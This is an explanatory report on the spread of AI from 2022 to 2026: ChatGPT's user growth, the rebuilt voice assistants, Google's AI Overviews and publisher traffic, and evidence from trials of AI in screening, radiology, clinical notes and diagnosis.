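ChatGPT had a million users within five days and 100 million within two months, according to Happy Mag's *ChatGPT just hit 1 billion monthly users*, though the second figure was an outside estimate of monthly users. OpenAI's own count of weekly users reached 100 million in November 2023, 800 million in October 2025 and 900 million in late February 2026. In August, Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6* reported that ChatGPT had passed a billion weekly users. OpenAI had announced a billion "active users" shortly before, but that figure covered all its products, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by 29 September, according to *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026), a report by the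 Russian news agency ПРАЙМ.

ChatGPT's weekly users rose twelvefold in just under three years, doubling about every ten months on average. They doubled three times in the two years to October 2025, then grew by only half over the next year. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) reports that ChatGPT reached a billion seven months later than OpenAI had projected, after growth slowed in autumn 2025. The quick climb from 1 billion to 1.2 billion came after OpenAI lifted message limits on free text chats, which may partly explain it.

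Comparisons with earlier products depend on the starting date. The Korea Times says Facebook took six years to reach a billion users, while The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* counts eight and a half from Facebook's launch. The shorter figure presumably starts in 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public. Far more people were online in 2026 than in 2012, when Facebook reached a billion users, and nobody needed a new device to try ChatGPT. Even so, ChatGPT's adoption was exceptionally fast. User counts are a limited measure of its consequences, since someone who asks for one recipe a week counts the same as someone who uses ChatGPT all day at work.

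### Rebuilding Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri

The companies that already had assistants in people's homes and on their phones moved more slowly. Amazon demonstrated an Alexa based on a language model in September 2023, began testing Alexa+ in February 2025, and opened it to all American Prime members on 4 February 2026. MacRumors' *Amazon's Alexa+ Now Free for All U.S. Prime Members* (2026) lists ordering takeaway, booking rides and scheduling home repairs among the assistant's functions. An early-access version did not reach Japan until 29 October, according to ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026).

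Google announced in March 2025 that Gemini, its language-model assistant, would replace Google Assistant on most Android phones by the end of that year, then postponed the change into 2026. BGR's *Why Is Google Getting Rid Of Assistant?* describes complaints from people who had switched that Gemini lacked features and overcomplicated its answers to simple questions. Google began removing the old assistant on 4 September 2026. By the end of the month, the removal had spread widely (Li, 2026, *Gemini fully replaces Google Assistant on Android*), and Simons (2026, *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini*) checked three phones and could no longer find the option to switch back.

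Apple had the most public trouble. In June 2024 it demonstrated a more capable Siri that could use personal data and whatever was on the screen, and it later aimed to release it in March 2026. Shrivastava's *Apple reportedly pushes back plans to release revamped Siri to iOS 27* relays a Bloomberg report that, in testing, the software sometimes misinterpreted requests or took too long to handle them. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would build on Gemini. The new Siri arrived with iOS 27 that autumn, more than two years after the demonstration. Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle an American lawsuit over the delay. In November, Apple was testing daily limits on features that run on its servers, with a paid option for heavier use.

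These delays make sense given what the old design did well. A hand-written alarm function works practically every time and costs almost nothing to run. A replacement that can reschedule a dinner but occasionally misses an alarm will annoy people who only wanted the alarm.

### Which part was sudden?

The model was the least sudden part of ChatGPT's arrival. OpenAI had offered GPT-3 to developers since 2020, and in January 2022 it made the versions trained to follow instructions their default. ChatGPT, released ten months later, used a similar method on a somewhat newer model. Anyone following the technology closely could already have tried most of what surprised the public.

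The chat interface was new to most people, but it was a small technical step. It put the model on a free web page and kept earlier turns of the conversation in view, so people could correct an answer instead of starting again. OpenAI released it as a "research preview", which suggests the company did not expect the response it got.

Adoption was sudden, at least in the first two months, but the capability that made it possible had been building up for years with few users. The older assistants changed on a different schedule, and an Android owner could have kept using Google Assistant until September 2026.

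## How has search changed, and who has lost traffic?

Since 2015, Google has gradually relied more on neural networks to choose which pages its search engine lists. Few users noticed because the list looked the same. In May 2024, Google began putting a machine-written answer above the links. That change was abrupt, and publishers blame it for much of their lost traffic.

### From matching words to matching meaning

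A search engine starts by crawling. Programs fetch web pages, follow the links on them, and fetch those pages too. The engine then builds an index, much like the one at the back of a book, which lists the pages containing each word. When someone types a query, the engine looks up the lists instead of reading the web. In a simple version, each query word $w$ that occurs on a page adds to the page's score, and rare words add more:

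$$\text{score} = \sum_{w} \log_{10}\frac{N}{n_w}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pages in the index and $n_w$ the number that contain the word. Suppose that, out of a million pages, 100,000 contain "water", 10,000 contain "tap" and 1,000 contain "cloudy". The words are worth 1, 2 and 3 points. For the query "cloudy tap water", an article about cloudy beer on tap scores 5, while a plumber's page about "milky water from the faucet" scores 1, although only the plumber's page answers the question. Real formulas also use page length and how often a word occurs, but they have the same weakness.

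Ranking puts the matching pages in order. Google's founders added a measure called PageRank, which gives a page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it. Engineers later combined it with hundreds of other signals, such as how recent a page is, and for years they tuned the mixture largely by hand.

Google added machine learning to search in stages. In 2015 it told Bloomberg about RankBrain, which represented words as vectors, or lists of numbers, that were similar for words with similar uses. RankBrain helped with queries that Google had never seen before, about 15% of the daily total. In 2019 Google added BERT, a transformer it had trained to fill in missing words from the words on both sides. In *Understanding Searches Better Than Ever Before* (2019), Google's Pandu Nayak gave the example "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa". The older system had missed the importance of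 "to" and returned pages for Americans visiting Brazil. Google expected BERT to help with one in ten English searches in the United States.

An engine can also find pages that share no words with the query. One network turns the query into a vector $q$, another turns each passage into a vector $p$, and the engine picks the passages whose vectors point in the most similar direction:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{q \cdot p}{|q|\,|p|}$$

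To take an invented example with two-number vectors, the query might be (0.8, 0.6), the plumber's page (0.6, 0.8) and the beer article (0.96, −0.28). The similarities to the query are 0.96 for the plumber's page and 0.60 for the beer article, so the plumber's page now ranks higher. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin et al., 2020) tested the idea using real Google queries and 21 million Wikipedia passages. The top 20 results included the answer 78% of the time with vectors and 59% with word matching. Word matching did better on another set of questions, whose writers could see the passage and tended to reuse its wording. Search engines therefore usually combine the two methods.

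### How Google produces an answer

Google now offers AI Overviews, which are summaries on the ordinary results page, and AI Mode, a separate, chat-like version of search. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), the overviews are generated by a custom Gemini model that runs alongside the usual ranking system.

When someone asks, "Why is my tap water cloudy, and is it safe to drink?", Google first decides whether to show an overview. Xu and colleagues submitted 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026, and Google showed an overview for 73% of those starting with "why" but only 9.5% of those not phrased as questions. Google then uses "query fan-out", which Search Engine Journal's *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* describes as running several searches at once on different parts of the question. One search might cover the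 causes of cloudiness and another the health risks. The system fetches passages for each search, and the model uses them to write a short answer with links.

A typical overview in the study cited eight pages. Nearly 30% of the cited sites did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same query. Fan-out may explain this, since a site can rank well for a narrower search that the system ran but the user never typed.

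A model given source passages is less likely to invent things, but it still can. Xu and colleagues split the overviews into 98,020 claims and used an automated check to compare each one with the cited pages. They classed 11.0% as unsupported. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with each other on 1.4%. About 58% of the overviews had at least one unsupported claim.

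These rates are probably too high. The researchers could not check claims against social media and video pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages had often changed by the time the researchers fetched them. Health answers did best, with 94.8% of their claims supported.

But a supported claim can be false. Soon after the launch, an overview recommended adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. The advice apparently came from an old joke on Reddit, so it would have counted as supported.

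Journalists who graded whole answers found more problems. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC collected about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and major inaccuracies in 20%. These assistants are different products from today's overviews and ran on older models, so the figures are a poor estimate of the overviews' error rate.

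### Two and a half years of AI answers

The table lists the main steps, with Google's own counts of users. The 2024 count comes from Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*, and the June 2026 counts come from Thubron's *Google ordered to let publishers in UK opt out of AI search*.

| Date | Step | Users |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | AI Overviews launch in the United States | |
| October 2024 | Overviews expand to more countries | Overviews: over 1 billion a month |
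| May to July 2025 | AI Mode opens to all American users | Overviews: over 2 billion a month |
| Autumn 2025 | AI Mode expands worldwide, in 40 languages | AI Mode: over 75 million a day |
| June 2026 | Google begins testing an opt-out for websites | Overviews: over 2.5 billion a month; AI Mode: over 1 billion a month |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen becomes the default model in AI Mode | |

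Google's AI Overviews reached a billion people in about five months because the company already had the audience. That count includes anyone who saw an overview, whether or not they wanted one, so it isn't comparable with the number of people who choose to open ChatGPT. The launch also didn't depend on a sudden advance in the models, as Microsoft's Bing had offered answers written from search results since early 2023.

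Google switched AI Mode to Hydrogen on 12 November, and also uses it for the hardest questions in AI Overviews. Clubic's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen débarque dans Google Search* reports Google's claim that Hydrogen invents over five times fewer statements than its predecessor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, though Google concedes that it still invents some. Xu and colleagues collected their data seven months before the switch, so their error rates don't apply to Hydrogen.

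### What the summaries do to clicks

Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of American adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary, and in 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits. Particle News reports that the sample covered 900 people and 68,879 searches, and that Google called the method unrepresentative.

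A bigger problem is that Google chooses which searches get a summary. It favours questions with a short factual answer or explanation, and people might click less after those even without a summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), a paper on the Pew data, therefore makes no claim about whether summaries cause people to click less.

A randomised experiment avoids this problem. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans who installed a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed the overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. Over 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or were unsure. The table shows the average number of clicks to outside websites per search, excluding advertisements.

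| Type of search | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Google produces an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| – at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| – lower on the page | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Google produces no overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Overviews cut clicks by 38% when they appeared. They raised the share of searches that ended without a click to an outside site from 54% to 72%, so more than half of these searches would have ended that way even without an overview. The bottom row is a check, because the extension had no overviews to hide in those searches and the two groups behaved almost identically.

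All of the loss came from overviews at the top of the page, so Google might preserve most of the clicks by moving overviews lower. However, Google did not place the overviews at random, and the searches with lower overviews may have been of a different kind.

The loss across all searches is smaller than 38%, since overviews appeared on only about 42% of them. If the other searches were unaffected, average clicks fell from about 0.62 to 0.53 per search, or roughly 16%. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) used the American launch as a natural experiment, comparing English Wikipedia articles with versions in other languages, and estimated that traffic fell by about 15%. The experiment that produced the 38% figure is better evidence of cause, although it covered only desktop users of Chrome who had signed up for paid research.

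### Which publishers lost visitors

Publishers' traffic from Google search fell by more than either estimate. *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026) reports figures from the analytics company Chartbeat for more than 2,500 news and other publishing sites. Visits from Google search fell by 33% worldwide in the year to November 2025, and by 38% in the United States. Sites offering weather, television listings or horoscopes were among those more likely to lose traffic, which makes sense because a summary can replace the whole visit.

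Measured from May 2023, however, the fall in the same data is only 21%. The two figures imply that Google traffic was about 18% higher in November 2024 than in May 2023, even though overviews had already launched. The American presidential election that November probably raised news traffic. Traffic did fall by a third, but part of that fall is likely to be a return from a peak.

Losses at individual sites are just as hard to attribute. AdExchanger's *The AI Search Reckoning Is Dismantling Open Web Traffic* reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and that the company then cut 21% of its staff. AI Overviews existed for only the last year of that period. The founder of the music site Stereogum blamed them for most of a 70% drop in advertising revenue, but also blamed Facebook and X for showing fewer links. The travel blog The Planet D closed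 after losing most of its readers.

Click rates showed signs of recovery in early 2026. The marketing agency Seer Interactive found that the click rate on searches with AI overviews rose from 1.3% in December 2025 to 2.4% in February, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews CTR shows early signs of recovery*. But Seer tracks its clients' searches, and large publishers were still losing visitors months later. Search Engine Journal (2026) reports that visits from Google to Ziff Davis sites fell by about 37% in the year to the third quarter. Tripadvisor wrote down the value of its hotels business by $369.5 million, largely because of changes in search. It also spent a larger share of its revenue on marketing as it replaced free traffic with paid traffic.

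### The click data that Britain ordered

Google had long known how many clicks its AI features sent to each website, but publishers did not. Press Gazette's *Google regulation crackdown in UK over AI use of publisher content* explains that publishers also could not keep their work out of the AI summaries without leaving Google's ordinary results. On 3 June 2026 Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, ordered Google to offer a separate opt-out, credit publishers with clear links and provide detailed figures on how users respond to publishers' content. The same day, Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced reports that counted how often a site appeared in AI features, but not how often users clicked through to it.

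Digiday's *Google expands AI search click data to publishers globally* reports that Google released the data to publishers worldwide two days before the 3 December deadline. Google said that nearly a third of clicks from its AI features went to sites the user had not visited in the past year, and that half of the sites appearing in those features daily had a higher click rate there than in search overall. Both statements could be true while total clicks fall, because a click rate leaves out people who would have visited a site if there had been no summary.

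Publishers have reported few results so far. One entertainment publisher told Digiday's *Media Briefing* that it was pleasantly surprised by its click rate, which was above 1%. Others did not yet have full access. Chris Dicker, who runs the publisher Candr Media, complained that exports are limited to 1,000 rows and that there are no figures from before the summaries arrived. The missing baseline is the more serious problem, because without it publishers can count the visits that AI features send but not the visits they prevent.

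*Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) reports on a website that opted out of these features and compared its traffic to measure their effect. The site may have gained some clicks on its ordinary listings as a result. If so, its net loss of clicks was less than the estimated 21%. Other sites may fare differently.

Few publishers seem likely to follow. Four told Digiday that even very low click rates would not persuade them to opt out. Google can still show a summary drawn from their competitors, so opting out doesn't restore the lost visits. Withdrawing from AI products more generally may also reduce traffic. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) compared publishers' traffic before and after they blocked AI companies' crawlers, and found that blocking reduced it.

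### Google's revenue and the competition from ChatGPT

Google's search revenue has kept growing while publishers have lost traffic. It rose by 19% in the first quarter of 2026 (Pichai, 2026, *Q1 2026 earnings call*). Growth slowed to about 12% in the third quarter, when revenue was $63 billion (TheWrap, 2026, *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*). In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, overviews had no measurable effect on ad clicks, though these clicks were too rare to rule out a small effect.

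Google also argues that AI features lead people to search more. Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026) quotes Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, crediting AI features with the fastest growth in queries in five years. His statement did not include the rate. Based on the experiment's results, queries would have to grow by about 18% to keep total clicks to websites steady. People whose overviews were removed searched as often as everyone else, which is some evidence against Google's explanation, although habits may take longer than two weeks to change.

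Google has also claimed that the clicks it does send are higher quality. In their later results, Agarwal and Sen report no difference in how long people stayed on the sites they visited or how quickly they left. People whose overviews had disappeared were as satisfied with their searches as the others.

ChatGPT has grown rapidly but has not visibly reduced Google's query volume. People now ask ChatGPT some questions they would once have asked Google, but they also make requests that nobody would have typed into a search box. Google's totals don't show the share of each.

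ChatGPT has replaced few of the visitors that publishers lost. It supplied 0.02% of the visits that Chartbeat's publishers received from other sites in late 2025. AdExchanger cites an estimate of 1% of traffic for all AI services combined, based on a different set of sites. OpenAI counted 353,356 mentions of Search Engine Journal in ChatGPT and 2,663 clicks through to it in the four weeks to 10 November 2026, or about one click for every 133 mentions.

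## What has changed in health care, and what has not?

Google could put AI answers in front of a billion people within months because it controlled the results page, but nobody has that kind of control over health care. A new tool has to satisfy regulators, insurers and the clinicians who use it, and a wrong answer can injure someone. Deep learning now helps doctors find more cancers in screening, and language models draft some of their notes. There is much less evidence that patients live longer as a result, and demand has risen for the doctors whose work looked easiest to automate.

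### How a network learns to grade a scan

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye, which can blind people with diabetes. Doctors look for it in photographs of the retina. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016) describes a network trained at Google on 128,175 of these photographs. A panel of 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees had graded each photograph between three and seven times.

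The team started with a network already trained to label ImageNet photographs, which made training faster and improved the results. They then trained the network's 22 million weights in the usual way, with the doctors' grades as the right answers. Nobody specified what a haemorrhage looks like, though the researchers think the network probably learned to recognise one.

The trained network outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the patient needs to see a specialist. The clinic chooses a threshold and refers patients who score above it. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, because the test flags more people both with and without the disease.

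On the larger of two sets of new photographs, Gulshan and colleagues reported 97.5% sensitivity and 93.4% specificity at a low threshold, and 90.3% sensitivity and 98.1% specificity at a high one. The table applies these rates to 10,000 people, assuming first that 8% have the disease, about the same share as in the study, and then that 2% do.

| Threshold and prevalence | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Share of flagged people who are ill |
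|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 8% ill | 780 | 20 | 607 | 56% |
| High, 8% ill | 722 | 78 | 175 | 80% |
| Low, 2% ill | 195 | 5 | 647 | 23% |
| High, 2% ill | 181 | 19 | 186 | 49% |

If $p$ is the share of people who are ill, the last column is

$$\frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - p)}$$

The network is equally accurate in all four rows, but at 2% prevalence and the low threshold, more than three-quarters of the people it flags are healthy. With 9,800 healthy people and only 200 sick ones, a small error rate among the healthy produces more false alarms than true ones. Screening programmes mostly look for rare diseases, so even a test with high specificity can worry many healthy people and send them to hospital.

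### From the test set to the clinic

The network did about as well as individual ophthalmologists, but its main results covered only photographs clear enough to grade fully, leaving out about 12% of those in the larger test set.

This mattered in Thailand, which had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses who used Google's system in eleven clinics. Patients could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist to read their photographs, while the system could in principle give a result within ten minutes. But the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in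 poor light. A patient whose image was rejected had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse could see no sign of disease. Slow internet connections added delays, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

The clinics produced fewer clear photographs, and Google had designed the system to reject unclear ones for safety. This does not mean that the network had become worse at grading clear photographs. Some clinics did benefit, and one nurse used the system to screen 1,000 patients on her own.

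In other cases accuracy itself falls. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) reports that a model's performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals, which may use different scanners or record data differently. Of the scan-reading models that reported their number of test sites in 2024, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. One radiologist described a model that labelled surgical staples as bleeding because staples create bright streaks in the image.

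A few systems do work without a doctor. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis (Sánchez, 2026), reports that IDx-DR, which also looks for diabetic retinopathy, had 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity in a trial of 900 people. American regulators allow it only for adults with no earlier diagnosis of the disease, and it has to refer the patient to a professional if the photographs are poor. Its maker accepts liability for its errors when clinics follow these rules, which few suppliers of medical AI do.

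### The forecast about radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, although he added that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected.

Ten years later, the United States has more radiologists but too few to meet demand. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* (2026) reports that the number in practice rose 12%, from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022. This was only slightly faster than population growth. Training places increased by 33% between 2010 and 2025. The American College of Radiology (ACR) counted 17.3% more radiologists in 2023 than in 2014, and says that imaging volume grew faster. It also found that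 the share leaving the profession each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, and that caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Works in Progress gives a lower pay figure of $520,000, up 48% from 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third over the same period, so the real increase was closer to a tenth, whereas pay would have fallen if the trade were becoming obsolete.

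Hinton corrected himself in a May 2025 interview with the New York Times. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*, he said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He added that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and that radiologists and AI would eventually read most scans together. The narrower claim is far easier to defend, since some models do match or beat radiologists at finding particular abnormalities. It doesn't justify the advice to stop training radiologists, which would have made sense only if reading images was nearly the whole job, hospitals were free to let software do it, and the number of scans stayed roughly the same.

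People who study the profession disagree about which of these assumptions was most wrong. One common explanation is that radiologists do much besides read scans. A Works in Progress essay cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. However, a reader of the essay pointed out that the total included meals, teaching and hands-on procedures that many radiologists don't perform, so the share for a typical scan reader is probably much higher. A November 2026 study in NEJM AI also weakens this explanation. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *هل ينجو الجَراح من الذكاء الاصطناعي بينما يواجه طبيب الأشعة خطر الاستبدال؟*, it found that 96% of Medicare payments in diagnostic radiology are for services that don't require a doctor's physical presence, so if radiologists' jobs are safe, hands-on work isn't the reason. The researchers did not test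 whether software could perform these services safely, and they did not forecast job losses.

Rules and liability seem a better explanation. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public insurers, pay for reading a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Many malpractice policies exclude diagnoses that software makes alone. Most products also detect only one finding in one type of scan. Replacing a radiologist would take dozens of them, and somebody would still have to notice anything they don't cover.

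Demand for scans has also grown. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27% more productive with ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans. The number of scans per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, because doctors order more scans when results come back sooner. An ageing population also adds to demand. AI could have an effect similar to that of digital images. But better and broader models would weaken some of these protections, and an insurer could change its payment rules within a year.

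### The trial in Swedish breast screening

In 1998, long before deep learning reached breast screening, American regulators approved software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. By 2010 it was used for about 74% of the country's mammograms, largely because Medicare paid extra for it. Works in Progress describes a study of 430,000 mammograms in which clinics that adopted the software carried out 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancer. Earlier trials had looked promising, so there was good reason to demand more than high test scores from deep learning systems.

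The MASAI trial in Sweden provides the best evidence so far. Swedish screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also see what the software had found.

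This cut the number of readings by 44%. If a tenth of examinations score 10 and get two readings, while the rest get one, then 1,000 examinations need 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, which is 45% fewer. Most of the saving therefore comes from dropping the second reader for examinations the software rates as low risk. That saving is not available in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

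| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers, a statistically significant difference. In an early analysis of about 80,000 women, 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm. But finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The final results therefore covered interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. If AI-supported reading catches dangerous tumours earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers.

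There were 12% fewer interval cancers with AI-supported screening, but this could easily be chance. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give a range from 35% fewer to 18% more. They designed the trial to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the lower rate as a further benefit, which the trial did not establish.

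AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Standard screening might have found most of the other extra cancers at a later round, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier, or those cancers might never have needed treatment. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, argues that the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

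Results from routine use in Germany are similar. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covered more than 460,000 women, and the detection rate was about 18% higher with AI. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the comparison is weaker than MASAI's. Overall, there is good evidence that AI can replace much of the second reading in European screening without missing more cancers, but whether it saves lives is unknown.

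### Colonoscopy with the software switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can draw a box around a suspected growth on the live video. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 patients in which doctors using such software found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it. In another trial, with 1,058 patients, the rates were 29.1% with the software and 20.3% without it. The gain in the first trial was mostly in small adenomas, and neither trial measured whether fewer people later developed cancer.

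Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues then asked how doctors who regularly used the software performed without it. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021, and that the researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI before that date with 648 done without it afterwards. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Hospitalist quotes Budzyń and Romańczyk as saying the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior".

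Chance is an unlikely explanation given the numbers, but other things may have changed when the software arrived. The patients may have been different. Venet Osmani, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the centres performed nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the later period, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired. The study lasted about six months, which seems too short for doctors to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. They may instead have become used to waiting for the box to appear and searched less actively without it. If so, regular sessions without AI might restore the habit of searching, but nobody has shown this yet.

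A 2004 mammography experiment found a similar problem while the software was in use. Specialists who saw computer prompts found barely half of the cancers in a set of films, while a separate group without prompts found 68%. The gap was widest for cancers the computer had missed, apparently because specialists took the lack of a prompt as reassurance.

### Language models in the consulting room

Doctors have taken up note-taking software faster than most other uses of language models. The software records and transcribes the consultation, then drafts a note for the doctor to correct. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two products or to their usual practice for two months. Doctors using Nabla spent 9.5% less time on their notes than those who kept to their usual practice.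 Doctors using Microsoft's DAX Copilot spent 1.7% less time, a difference that could be due to chance.

These savings are small for a product that people often call transformative. But the doctors used the software in only about 30% of visits, so the average may understate the time it saves on each note it is used for. The software may also make the work less draining. Afshar and colleagues (2025) gave 66 clinicians in Wisconsin a similar product at staggered, randomly chosen dates, and the clinicians reported less exhaustion and disengagement once they had it.

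Diagnosis is a harder test. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders scored both the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, no real difference. Sánchez highlights that GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

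The doctors could have got better answers from GPT-4, but they mostly didn't benefit from having it. Some asked it narrow questions, as they would a search engine, while the researchers had given it the whole case with a carefully written prompt. The result is weaker evidence that GPT-4 could replace a doctor, because someone had already examined the patient and written down the relevant facts.

Nori and colleagues at Microsoft addressed part of this objection in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). They turned 304 difficult published cases into a step-by-step exercise in which the system had to ask questions and order tests. The best version of their system diagnosed 85.5% of the cases correctly, against an average of 20% for 21 doctors who attempted some of them. But the doctors were generalists facing rare diseases, and the researchers did not let them look things up or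 ask colleagues, which they would do in practice.

Doctors can also gain from a model's help. In a later randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, 92 doctors decided how to treat patients in written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, but took longer over each case.

The most informative study of real patients comes from Nairobi, where Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics, built a tool called AI Consult with OpenAI. The tool reads the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red means the clinician should stop and reconsider. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, with clinicians randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. Independent doctors reviewed the records of 5,666 visits and found that clinicians with AI Consult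 made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

The tool needed more than a good model. At first, clinicians often left red warnings unresolved, and Penda had to coach them and change the timing of the warnings. The tool interrupted only when it found a possible problem, which also meant that busy clinicians didn't have to think of the right question.

One reason for caution is that OpenAI employees helped to run the study. Another is that the reviewers judged written records, so a tool that improved the notes could make the care look better than it was. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so detecting an effect on their health would require a much larger study.

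### Patients who ask a chatbot

People without medical training have even more trouble getting a model's knowledge out of it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults short descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home.

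When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. They did no better than the comparison group at this or at choosing the right kind of care. In their conversations, participants left out important symptoms, and the models gave several possibilities without making clear which to take seriously.

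These models are now old, and a newer one might produce better questions. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and someone with real chest pain may describe it more carefully. Still, the experiment shows why high scores on medical exam questions are weak evidence of how useful a chatbot will be to the public.

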